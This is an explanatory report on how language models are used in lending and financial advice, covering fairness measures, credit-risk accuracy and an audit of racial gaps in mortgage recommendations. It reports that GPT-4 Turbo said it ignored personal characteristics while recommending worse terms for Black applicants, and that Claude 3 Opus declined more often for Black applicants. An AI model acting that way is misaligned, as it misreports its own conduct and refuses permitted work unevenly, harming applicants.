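# Fairness and Efficacy of Language Models in Financial Decisions

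## Where language models enter financial decisions and how fairness is measured

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a system that developers train on text to predict the next word and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that run on such models. People ask these chatbots about savings and debt, banks build models into customer service, and researchers have tested models as loan officers, stock analysts and financial advisers. Researchers study how good the answers are (efficacy) and whether they differ by a person's race, gender or knowledge of finance (fairness).

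Language models enter financial decisions in several ways. Households ask general chatbots what to do with their money. Banks offer customers their own assistants. Lenders and analysts give a model a file and ask for a recommendation. Borrowers write loan applications with a chatbot's help, and lenders read the result. Who sees the output matters because a saver can at least question a chatbot's recommendation, while a loan applicant may be harmed by one that only the lender saw.

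### How many people ask, and what they ask for

Estimates of household use range from 7% to about 80%, largely because pollsters asked different people different questions. Walster and Waters reported in *The Early Adopters* that 7% of people in a US survey had used a chatbot for financial advice in 2025, up from 3% a year before. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* describes a later poll by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones, in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool and 32% had asked a professional adviser. Gallup polled 5,075 adults in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the 18% is roughly one in seven of all adults.

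Gallup also sorted people by how well their finances supported the life they wanted. Among people seeking guidance, 21% of those under financial stress had used AI and 14% had used an adviser, compared with 15% and 60% of the most financially content. So flawed chatbot advice would somewhat more often reach people who have no professional to correct it.

Many more people ask AI about their finances than act on the answers. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 US adults in which 25% had used AI for their finances in some way. Only 9% had made a saving, budgeting or spending decision based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

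British investors report heavier use. *AI and Investing*, by the polling firm Opinium, surveyed 836 UK retail investors in June 2026 with the Investment Association, a trade body. It found that 54% had used AI for information about investing and 43% would use it when choosing where to invest. Research published the same month by Fidelity International, an asset manager, produced a figure of 23%, but it asked about using AI to inform investment decisions, according to Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026). The highest figure, four in five, comes from *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them. Of these, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone,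 and 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information.

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit to. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 paid volunteers in the US and India, from August to October 2025. Half of the US users had at least one conversation about financial services, though such conversations made up only 5.1% of the total. The paper also classified these conversations by how much authority the user gave the chatbot. In the US, 63.5% of the financial conversations included a request for information and 58.6% a request for analysis or advice (one conversation could count as both). In 0.3%, the user asked the chatbot to carry something out, such as a payment or a budgeting task. The volunteers were younger than the general population, and the program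 that classified the conversations made a fair number of mistakes, but 0.3% is so small that neither problem changes the conclusion that people rarely asked chatbots to carry out financial tasks in 2025.

The same histories give a rough upper bound on how often people write financial documents this way. Users asked for a piece of text, code or an image in 8.5% of the US financial conversations. Loan applications can be only part of that category, which also includes requests for things like a salary calculator or a reply to an email about credit.

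### How far lenders let a model decide

The number of bank assistants is a poor measure of how widely banks use language models, because not all assistants use them. Bank of America's Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, runs on older language-processing software and predefined responses, according to *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). But newer systems are spreading. In 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI (AI that can take actions by itself) in customer-facing processes, including fraud alerts and customer assistance.

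In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms had AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. But that figure covers every kind of AI, including the statistical scoring models that lenders used long before chatbots. The European Central Bank (ECB) asked 13 banks specifically about generative AI in meetings between May and August 2025. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it. The banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons for not using it. People still made the credit decisions, except on small retail loans, where banks often automate them.

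More recent UK figures show that financial firms widely use AI agents but give them limited autonomy. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support staff decisions, and 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year.

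Usually, a language model recommends and a person decides. This limits the harm from the model's bias only if the person sometimes disagrees, because a loan officer who accepts nearly every recommendation passes on nearly all of that bias.

### What counts as a good answer

Researchers judge efficacy by several yardsticks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most natural standard for judging a financial decision is what happened later, such as whether the borrower repaid or the share price rose. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used monthly repayments to judge a lender's prices. But outcomes take years to arrive and involve luck, and nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

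A quicker method is to compare the model's recommendation with the judgement of an expert, such as a loan officer or adviser. Greubel and colleagues cite work in which model recommendations differed systematically from professional advice, but a difference does not show which was wrong, and experts have biases of their own.

Economic theory can also supply the standard. A life cycle model, for example, sets out how much a person should spend, save and hold in shares at each age, given uncertain income and returns. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with what such theory prescribes. This method can assess advice before anyone can observe how people's finances turn out, but the result depends on the theory's assumptions about risk, returns and what people want.

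A model's financial decision is easiest to judge when the choice has one correct answer, though few real choices do. Greubel and colleagues built such a choice from two funds that track the same index. Each fund takes a commission from every purchase and a percentage of the final value. In an invented example, fund A charges a commission of $1 and 10% at the end, while fund B charges $5 and 2%. An investor who puts in $40 a month gets (40 − 1) × 0.90 = 35.1 times the market's growth from A, and (40 − 5) × 0.98 = 34.3 times the same growth from B. A returns more whatever the market does, which makes B a dominated option. At $100 a month, B returns more, 93.1 against 89.1. In both cases, the answer can be marked right or wrong without taking a view about risk.

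### Four measures of fairness

"Fair" has at least four exact meanings in this literature.

- Same answer when only the group changes. Take an application with contents x and attach a signal of group A or group B, such as a name. The decision D must satisfy D(x, A) = D(x, B).
- Equal approval rates. The lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. Auditors often divide one group's rate by the other's and call the result an adverse impact ratio.
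- Equal error rates. Among people who would repay, the lender turns down the same share of each group. Among people who would default, it approves the same share of each group.
- Equal meaning of a score, or calibration. Of the applicants to whom the lender assigns a 10% risk of default, 10% default in each group.

An audit study tests the first of these. The researcher submits cases that are identical except for the group signal and compares the answers. Economists used matched résumés to audit employers long before anyone applied the method to software. It suits language models because a researcher can submit the same loan file thousands of times, which would be impractical with a human loan officer. Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, attached gender labels to otherwise identical requests for investment advice. An audit cannot detect a rule that ignores the label but still disadvantages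 one group more than another.

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It includes using race to predict a borrower's risk, even if the lender bears no ill will. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. In lending, Coots and colleagues explain, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business justification, so unequal approval rates can start a disparate impact case but do not decide it.

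The measures conflict. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 20 in group A and 40 in group B who would default. Its score gives each applicant a risk of either 10% or 60% and is accurate for both groups. The lender approves only the applicants with a 10% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 10% risk, all approved | 80 | 40 |
| Defaults among them | 8 | 4 |
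| Applicants at 60% risk, all denied | 20 | 60 |
| Would-be defaults among them | 12 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Share of repayers denied | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Share of defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% |

This lender passes two tests. Applicants with the same score get the same decision whatever their group, and a given score means the same thing for everyone. It fails the other two badly. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, and applicants in group B who would have repaid are four times as likely to be rejected as those in group A.

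Correcting one fairness measure worsens another. To approve 80 people in group B, the lender must accept 40 applicants at 60% risk, which raises the default rate among group B's borrowers from 10% to 35%. To deny only 10% of group B's repayers, it must accept 45 applicants at 60% risk. It then approves 31 of the group's 40 defaulters, or 78%, compared with 40% in group A. Both corrections are also disparate treatment, because two people with the same score get different decisions based on their group.

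The conflict does not come from the choice of numbers. Let p be a group's default rate, q the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves, m the share of its repayers whom the lender denies, and d the default rate among approved applicants. Counting people gives

d / (1 − d) = [q / (1 − m)] × [p / (1 − p)].

If two groups have the same q and m but a different p, then d must also differ, unless the lender approves no defaulters. For the denied applicants to match too, the lender would have to predict perfectly. Whether a model is reported as "fair" or "biased" therefore depends on the measure chosen, and when default rates differ between groups, another measure will often lead to the opposite conclusion.

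### The comparison: human lenders and ordinary algorithms

A biased model might still be an improvement on what lenders already do, so their existing record matters. For US mortgages, the best evidence comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), a working paper of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The paper uses confidential data on credit scores, debts, loan sizes and the recommendations of government underwriting software, which is not allowed to use race or a stand-in for it such as neighbourhood. Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower than White applicants'. Among applicants with similar risk, the gap in denial rates with White applicants shrank to 2 percentage points for Black applicants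 and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study from the early 1990s, using similarly detailed data, had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even the remaining gap may overstate disparate treatment. Bhutta and colleagues ranked lenders by how readily they denied White applicants of a given observed risk. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained minority denials, and the most lenient had almost none. Strict lenders would produce this pattern if they considered something missing from the data, such as cash reserves, on which minority applicants are weaker on average. Giacoletti and colleagues (2023), however, used the timing of loans within the month to attribute at least half of a 7-point gap to disparate treatment, though their gap did not account for credit scores. A small gap among similar applicants also does not explain why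 credit scores differ between groups. Bhutta and colleagues trace part of that difference to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

The mortgage study concerns people working alongside software, whereas Coots and colleagues examined a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or gender. They compared the lender's profit across groups, using 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same, and a group that earns the lender more is paying too much for its actual risk.

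Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. So relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men got favourable prices and women got poor ones. This is more surprising because the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. Differences in how people shop for loans did not explain the gaps either.

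The likely cause was poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt one from the same inputs. Their version underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender watching only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

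The researchers estimate that the correction would cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise approvals of women by 1.5 points. It would also be illegal, because the model would be using race and gender to decide. The audit covers only one lender, and it infers race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. It also tests prices, so it could miss unfair rejections. Still, it shows in real loans, as the invented table does in arithmetic, that even when a system doesn't use group membership, its scores can mean different things for people in different groups.

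Blindness to race is hard to guarantee with a language model. The developers of a conventional score choose each input, so they can leave out race and its obvious proxies, which are features that someone could use to infer it. A model that reads an applicant's file as text receives the name, the city and the wording of the letter along with the income, and these details can act as proxies.

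## How accurately language models judge credit risk

A language model can rank borrowers by risk without training on a lender's past loans. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it ranked them less accurately than the statistical models lenders already use.

### From a table row to a risk estimate

Lenders usually store applications in a table, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact. Before a language model can use a row, software has to write it out as text, and there are many ways to do this. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) shows the same applicant as a list of labels and values (age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months) and as an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a 48-month loan.

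The prompt then adds instructions and sometimes examples. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 12 past credit-card clients, half of whom had defaulted, and asked about new clients in batches of 20. Each record had 23 columns, such as credit limit, age and recent repayments. For each new client, the model returned a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of default. A lender could act on the prediction, or rank clients by the probability and choose its own cut-off. But the model generates the probability as text, so there is no guarantee that 30% of the clients it puts at 0.3 will default.

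To fit a classifier, a computer uses thousands of past loans with known outcomes to find the rule that best separates repayers from defaulters. Logistic regression gives each column a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of default. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of splits such as whether the last payment was late. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression remains the standard in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), although a benchmark of 41 classifiers found that combining many models adds 0.03 to 0.05 to the AUC.

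### Language models against fitted classifiers

Datta and Prahallad trained their classifiers on data from 24,000 clients, then compared the classifiers with Claude on 2,000 other clients, of whom 22.1% defaulted. Recall is the share of defaulters that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged clients who default.

| | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.247 | 0.708 |
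| Random forest | 0.790 | 0.373 | 0.668 |
| Claude, all 23 columns | 0.719 | 0.473 | 0.525 |
| Claude, the forest's top 8 columns | 0.723 | 0.543 | 0.515 |
| Claude, top 8 columns plus the forest's prediction | 0.782 | 0.491 | about 0.56 |

(The 0.56 is a calculation from recall and the F1 score, a single number that combines recall and precision.)

Given one client who defaulted and one who repaid, the forest ranked the defaulter as riskier 79% of the time and Claude 72%. Claude still had higher recall, catching about 209 of the 442 defaulters to the forest's 165, because it flagged more people. It also flagged about 189 clients who repaid, compared with the forest's 82. A lender following Claude instead of the forest would avoid about 44 more defaults but turn away about 107 more clients who would have repaid. That would be profitable only if a default costs the lender more than 2.4 times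 what it earns from a client who repays.

A lender can raise any model's recall by lowering the cut-off, so Claude's higher recall doesn't mean that it is better at spotting defaulters. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers added extra copies of past defaulters' records to the forest's training data. Its recall rose to 0.561 at a precision of about 0.51, on a larger test set of 6,000 clients. That roughly equals Claude's best recall at the same precision.

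The AUC is also an imperfect guide for lenders, because it averages over every possible cut-off and a lender uses only one. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) examines this problem for companies that decide which delinquent borrowers to help. A company that knows how much it can fund should compare models at that level of funding. In one example, one company is right to choose a score with an AUC of 0.80 over one with an AUC of 0.70, and another is right to do the opposite.

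Claude improved most when its prompt included the random forest's prediction. Telling it to "act as a trained Random Forest" made no significant difference. Giving the forest Claude's answers as an extra input made no significant difference either, because Claude had only the columns that the forest already used and its answers added no new information. A lender with a good classifier therefore gains little by passing the same table through a language model.

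Smaller open models trailed by a similar margin on loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016. They trained LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, on 80% of the loans and prompted three language models without examples. LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, lower than LightGBM alone.

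Even 0.67 probably overstates how well Gemma can judge risk from a borrower's finances. The columns included LendingClub's own risk grade and the interest rate it had set, so the lender had already done much of the risk assessment. The grade influenced all three language models more than any other column the paper lists.

Two other papers report similar results. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) tested a GPT model by asking it to answer as a borrower with a given credit profile. The model did worse than gradient boosting on all three measures, though gradient boosting itself reached an AUC of only 0.643. Training a language model on credit records does not necessarily close the gap. *LendNova* (2026) reports that after six versions, such a model still had an AUC 3.63% below the industry baseline.

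A stronger model that reasons at length might do better than the models in these tests. Datta and Prahallad turned off Claude's extended reasoning and used one dataset and one draw of 12 examples. AlMarri and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. But the patterns that predict default are partly specific to a lender's customers, and a model may not find them by reasoning about a single customer's record.

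Language models look more useful when a lender has few past loans. Given 12 examples, Claude came within 0.014 AUC of a logistic regression fitted to 24,000 clients. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 studies, also describes successes for GPT models when data are scarce. A new lender, or an established one entering a new market, might reasonably start with a language model and switch to a classifier as its records grow.

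A lender can't use any of these AUCs to predict accuracy on its own customers, because some datasets are much easier than others. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.954 with a combination of fitted models on a public set of 32,581 applications. Comparing two models is informative only when both are tested on the same applicants.

### The same applicant in a different format

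A language model's answer can depend on how an applicant's data is worded, unlike that of a fitted classifier, which receives details such as age as numbers. Azime and colleagues tested this with ten open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA families (FinMA's developers trained its models further on financial tasks). They used three public datasets, from Ghana, Germany and the US, the largest with 1,451 applications.

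Given a plain list of labels and values and no examples, none of the models beat a simple logistic regression, and most did no better than approving or denying every applicant. Other formats changed the results, but none was best for every model and dataset. Llama-3-70B did best on the Ghanaian data with full sentences, while the FinMA models did best on the German data with simpler formats. A few combinations of model and format slightly outperformed logistic regression. Adding examples of past loans to the prompt helped more consistently than changing the format, raising F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6%.

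The researchers also compared the models' approval rates for men and women, both among all applicants and among those who would repay (two of the fairness measures from the previous section). With the plain list, approval rates for male and female repayers differed by 17 percentage points for Gemma-2-27B in the US data and 16 points for FinMA-7B-full in the German data, compared with 1 and 8 points for logistic regression. Formats closer to natural language tended to give higher F1 scores but also wider gaps between men and women. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably make the models fairer. With eight examples, some formats produced gaps of more than 10 points in the Ghanaian data.

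No test set had more than about 290 people, which is too few to support much of a conclusion about any one gap. A rule that approved applicants at random, and so could not discriminate, produced gaps among repayers of 38 points in the German data and 35 points in the US data. Llama-3-8B showed no gap on any dataset, but that result can mislead too, because a model that gives everyone the same answer would also show no gap.

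The effect of format is still a practical problem, because an applicant's result can depend on how a programmer laid out the file. If a lender audits a model with files in one format but makes decisions with files in another, the audit does not cover the system the lender uses.

### Loan officers' notes

Language models might add more when the evidence is already text. Economists use the term "soft information" for evidence about a borrower that comes from text or conversation rather than numbers such as a credit score. It can come from a loan officer's notes or from borrowers' own descriptions, though a chatbot may now have written those descriptions.

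*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses bank officers' notes on 2,460 small-business loans that a Chinese bank made in 2008 and 2009. The officers had visited the businesses and written down their impressions of the owner, the owner's willingness to repay, and the assets and debts. In February 2023, the researchers pasted each note into ChatGPT and asked which factors supported repayment and which could lead to default. Another program turned the text into numbers, and a conventional classifier, rather than ChatGPT, used them to make the prediction.

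The classifier had an AUC of 0.616 with only the usual financial and personal data. Adding the officers' notes raised it to 0.667, and adding ChatGPT's version of the notes instead raised it to 0.710. Most of the benefit from ChatGPT's version came from its list of reasons the borrower might default. The officers wrote less about borrowers who later defaulted than about those who repaid (164 words versus 210), while ChatGPT wrote more about the defaulters (406 versus 354).

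But ChatGPT's rewriting made it harder to pick out the very riskiest borrowers. On a measure based on precision and recall, the classifier scored 0.203 with the officers' notes and 0.099 with ChatGPT's version. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT softened the language and so removed some of the officers' warnings. They also estimated that the bank would earn more using the officers' notes if it rejected up to about 70 of the 738 borrowers in the test set, and would generally earn more using ChatGPT's version if it rejected more than that. The most profitable policy was to reject fewer than 20, so the officers' notes were more useful to the bank.

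These results rest on very few defaults, only 60 in the whole sample and about 18 in the test set. Moving one of those 18 borrowers from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.056, which is more than ChatGPT's advantage over the officers' notes. The study is a good reason to try language models on loan files, but it is weak evidence of how much they help.

### Reasons for a refusal

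Lenders could also keep their existing classifier and use a language model to explain its scores. US law requires lenders to give reasons for certain credit decisions, but the reasons for a score are not obvious when a classifier combines hundreds of decision trees. Methods such as SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs, so a lender can see how much income or debt contributed to it. A language model could turn the resulting table of numbers into a letter to the applicant.

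*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on LendingClub loans. When given the ranked list of reasons, the models reproduced it correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. In the one error, a model wrote "Months" instead of "Years" in a column name.

The language models did badly when they had to work out for themselves why a classifier made its prediction. They received the borrower's data and the prediction, and had to name the four of 24 columns that mattered most to it. For a gradient boosting classifier, they found between 10% and 23% of the true top four on average. Picking columns at random would find 17%. Two worked examples raised the range to between 20% and 38%. The best result for any language model was 52%, when it was given examples and the classifier was a logistic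 regression.

Language models' explanations of their own predictions can also be wrong. In the test by AlMarri and colleagues, Gemma's explanation was that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but high ratios raised the chance of repayment it predicted.

A language model given the right reasons for a credit decision may still explain it badly when it writes freely. Geng and colleagues asked only for a ranked list in a strict format, whereas Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the contribution of each input and had it write the full rationale. They found that the narratives failed in a way that better prompts alone did not fix. A rejected applicant who receives a wrong explanation might spend a year paying down a debt that had little to do with the refusal. It is safer to calculate the reasons separately and check that the rejection letter matches them.

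### What loan officers add

Human review could correct some of these errors. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the value of such review in small-business lending, but the system in the study mainly uses methods such as gradient boosting on more than 20,000 variables and adds language models only "when applicable". The results show how officers work with an algorithm, and may not carry over to a chatbot whose recommendations come with fluent written arguments.

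The lender, a Chinese company, had let the algorithm decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then limited what it could charge risky borrowers, and the algorithm rejected too many applicants. The company brought back loan officers, who now receive the algorithm's recommendation, meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes and make the decision. The algorithm had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Officers also lent more than it recommended (an average of 161,846 yuan against 126,947) and charged less interest (14.5% against 18.2%).

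Officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, slightly less than the estimated 13,377 under the algorithm's terms. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but some large losses pulled down their average. The comparison is uncertain because nobody observed how borrowers would have behaved under the algorithm's terms. It assumes they would have repaid just as well at a higher interest rate, and it credits the algorithm with profits on loans it would have refused. It also leaves out any good applicants whom officers rejected.

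Officers' contribution to profit varied with the case and their working conditions. It was higher by about 0.9% of the amount lent when an officer's comments mentioned that the borrower's family would help with the loan. It was lower by about 1% when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, and by 1.4% when the borrower had loans elsewhere, which made the case more complicated. Officers also did worse in the last working hour on Fridays and when they were behind their colleagues on approvals. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that officers help when they learn something the algorithm lacks and do harm when they are biased, rushed or overloaded.

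Incentives also seem to matter. From July 2024, the company evaluated officers on default rates as well as the number of approvals. After that, soft information helped more, and hometown ties and Friday afternoons no longer had a detectable effect. But complicated cases reduced the officers' contribution even more than before.

A trial at a bank should give more direct evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered plan to train general AI models on the bank's past loans and test the resulting assistant with its officers. The trial involves 200 officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without the assistant, and the rest get one of two versions. The researchers will compare approval rates and loan performance, and will measure whether officers follow the assistant when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. The registry lists the trial as ongoing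 until September 2027, with no results yet.

### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Experiments give little reason to expect reviewers to notice discriminatory recommendations and override them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The advice came from either a generic system that discriminated or a system programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice.

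EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that using the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, because participants still brought their own biases to the decision. Follow-up interviews described in the European Commission's summary suggest that participants also put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer may therefore accept a recommendation even after noticing that it is biased.

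People deferred to AI even more in a hiring experiment, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Without AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, even participants who rated it as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Hiring differs from lending, but in both, reviewers use a file to judge someone they don't know.

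How lenders ask loan officers to use AI recommendations may affect the officers' decisions. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers received such recommendations. Officers encouraged to evaluate them critically, rather than accept them automatically, made more accurate and fairer decisions.

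## How race and other group labels change lending recommendations

Language models from 2023 and 2024 recommended worse mortgage terms for applicants described as Black than for otherwise identical applicants described as White. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence, from tests of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The August 2025 revision uses the same models, which are now several generations old.

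The researchers chose mortgages because US law regulates them strictly and the models' training data includes the text of those laws, so a model might be especially careful here. They did not expect banks to approve mortgages with an off-the-shelf chatbot. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

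### Six versions of each application

The audit began with 1,000 real applications from 2022 that US lenders disclosed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. All were for 30-year loans on the borrower's main home. Lenders had approved 92% of them, at an average interest rate of 4.98%. The public records don't include credit scores, so the researchers assigned three to each application: 640 (fair), 715 (about the US average) and 790 (very good). They paired each score with each of two race labels, "Black" and "White", which made six versions of every application and 6,000 in total.

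The prompt listed the credit score, loan amount, property value, income, state, race, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and debt-to-income ratio. The model had to reply with a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps. The researchers sent each version as a separate request, so the model could not compare versions. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

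They then fitted this regression to the answers:

recommendation = a × credit score + b × Black + loan effect + error

The loan effect, which economists call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 applications. It accounts for everything the six versions of an application have in common, such as the income and the size of the loan. The regression therefore compares only versions of the same application, and b is the average change in the recommendation when "White" becomes "Black" and nothing else changes. The effect of race is harder to isolate in real lending data, because Black and White applicants also differ in other ways.

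### What GPT-4 Turbo recommended

GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the audit, approved 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black versions, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It recommended an average interest rate of 4.38% for White applicants and 4.73% for Black applicants, a gap of 35 basis points. Bhutta and colleagues found that real lenders' denial rates for Black and White applicants of similar risk differed by about 2 percentage points.

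The gaps were larger for riskier loans. The regression gives these estimates at the three credit scores:

| Credit score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 | 49 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 35 |
| 790 | 2.6 | 21 |

Debt had a similar effect. The approval gap was roughly 15 points for applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of about 47% (the average was 37%).

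This pattern in approvals arises partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all of the safest applications, which left little room for race to make a difference. The researchers also fitted a logistic model, which measures changes in the odds of approval, and found that the word "Black" cut the odds by about 70%. The cut did not vary significantly with debt or loan-to-value ratio. A cut of that size lowers a 99% chance of approval to 97%, but a 90% chance to 73%. This ceiling on approvals does not apply to interest rates, where the gap also grew with risk.

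The paper works out what this would cost a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and a loan of $334,000, the average in the data. A White borrower with that score would pay 5.41%, and the Black borrower 5.88%. For a loan L repaid over 360 months at a monthly rate r, the payment is

L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−360).

That comes to about $1,878 a month for the White borrower and $1,977 for the Black borrower. The $99 difference adds up to about $35,700 over 30 years, or less if the borrower sells the home or refinances early.

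When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same prompt and applications three months later, in July 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown to 13.5 points and its interest rate gap to 44 basis points. An audit of a model that runs on a developer's servers can therefore go out of date even if the lender changes nothing.

### The gap in credit-score points

The paper also expresses the gaps as how many more credit-score points a Black applicant would need to get the same treatment. It gives two pairs of figures, from different experiments.

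| | Approval | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | about 120 points | about 30 points |
| Average across models | 52 points | 22 points |

The first row comes from the main experiment, and the second from the one that compared eight models. The approval average covers only seven of them, because Llama 3 8B approved everybody. (The paper also gives the 22 as 24 in one place, but its regression results work out at 22.)

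Each figure is the racial gap divided by the effect of a higher credit score. For GPT-4 Turbo, a score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the gap of 8.5 percentage points equals 8.5 / 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points of credit score. This result is large partly because GPT-4 Turbo's approvals depended so little on the score. Among White applicants alone, an extra 61 points raised approvals by only 1.9 percentage points. On that basis, the gap would equal about 270 points, far more than the experiment's 150-point range. The interest rate figure is more reliable, since it is 31 points using all applicants and 34 using only White applicants.

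### The other seven models

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval gaps varied widely.

| Model | Share approved | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 1.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | none | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 0.3 (not significant) | 23.7 |
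| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 version | 58% | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | 86% | 8.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 version | 87% | −0.3 (not significant) | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 version | 91% | 8.5 | 35.2 |

The two Llama models approved almost everyone, so their small approval gaps are not evidence of fairness. Both still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

More capable models were not consistently fairer. Anthropic's stronger model, Opus, had a much larger approval gap than Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo improved between 2023 and 2024, but GPT-4 Turbo had larger gaps than the older GPT-4.

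Opus also declined to answer more often when the applicant was Black. It gave a usable reply to nearly all the White versions but only 74% of the Black ones, even though the researchers tried each prompt up to ten times. The reason given in its longer replies was often discomfort with making a recommendation when the file included race, but the White versions included race too. A lender using such a model would have to process more of its Black applicants' files some other way, perhaps with a delay.

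### Other groups, names and cities

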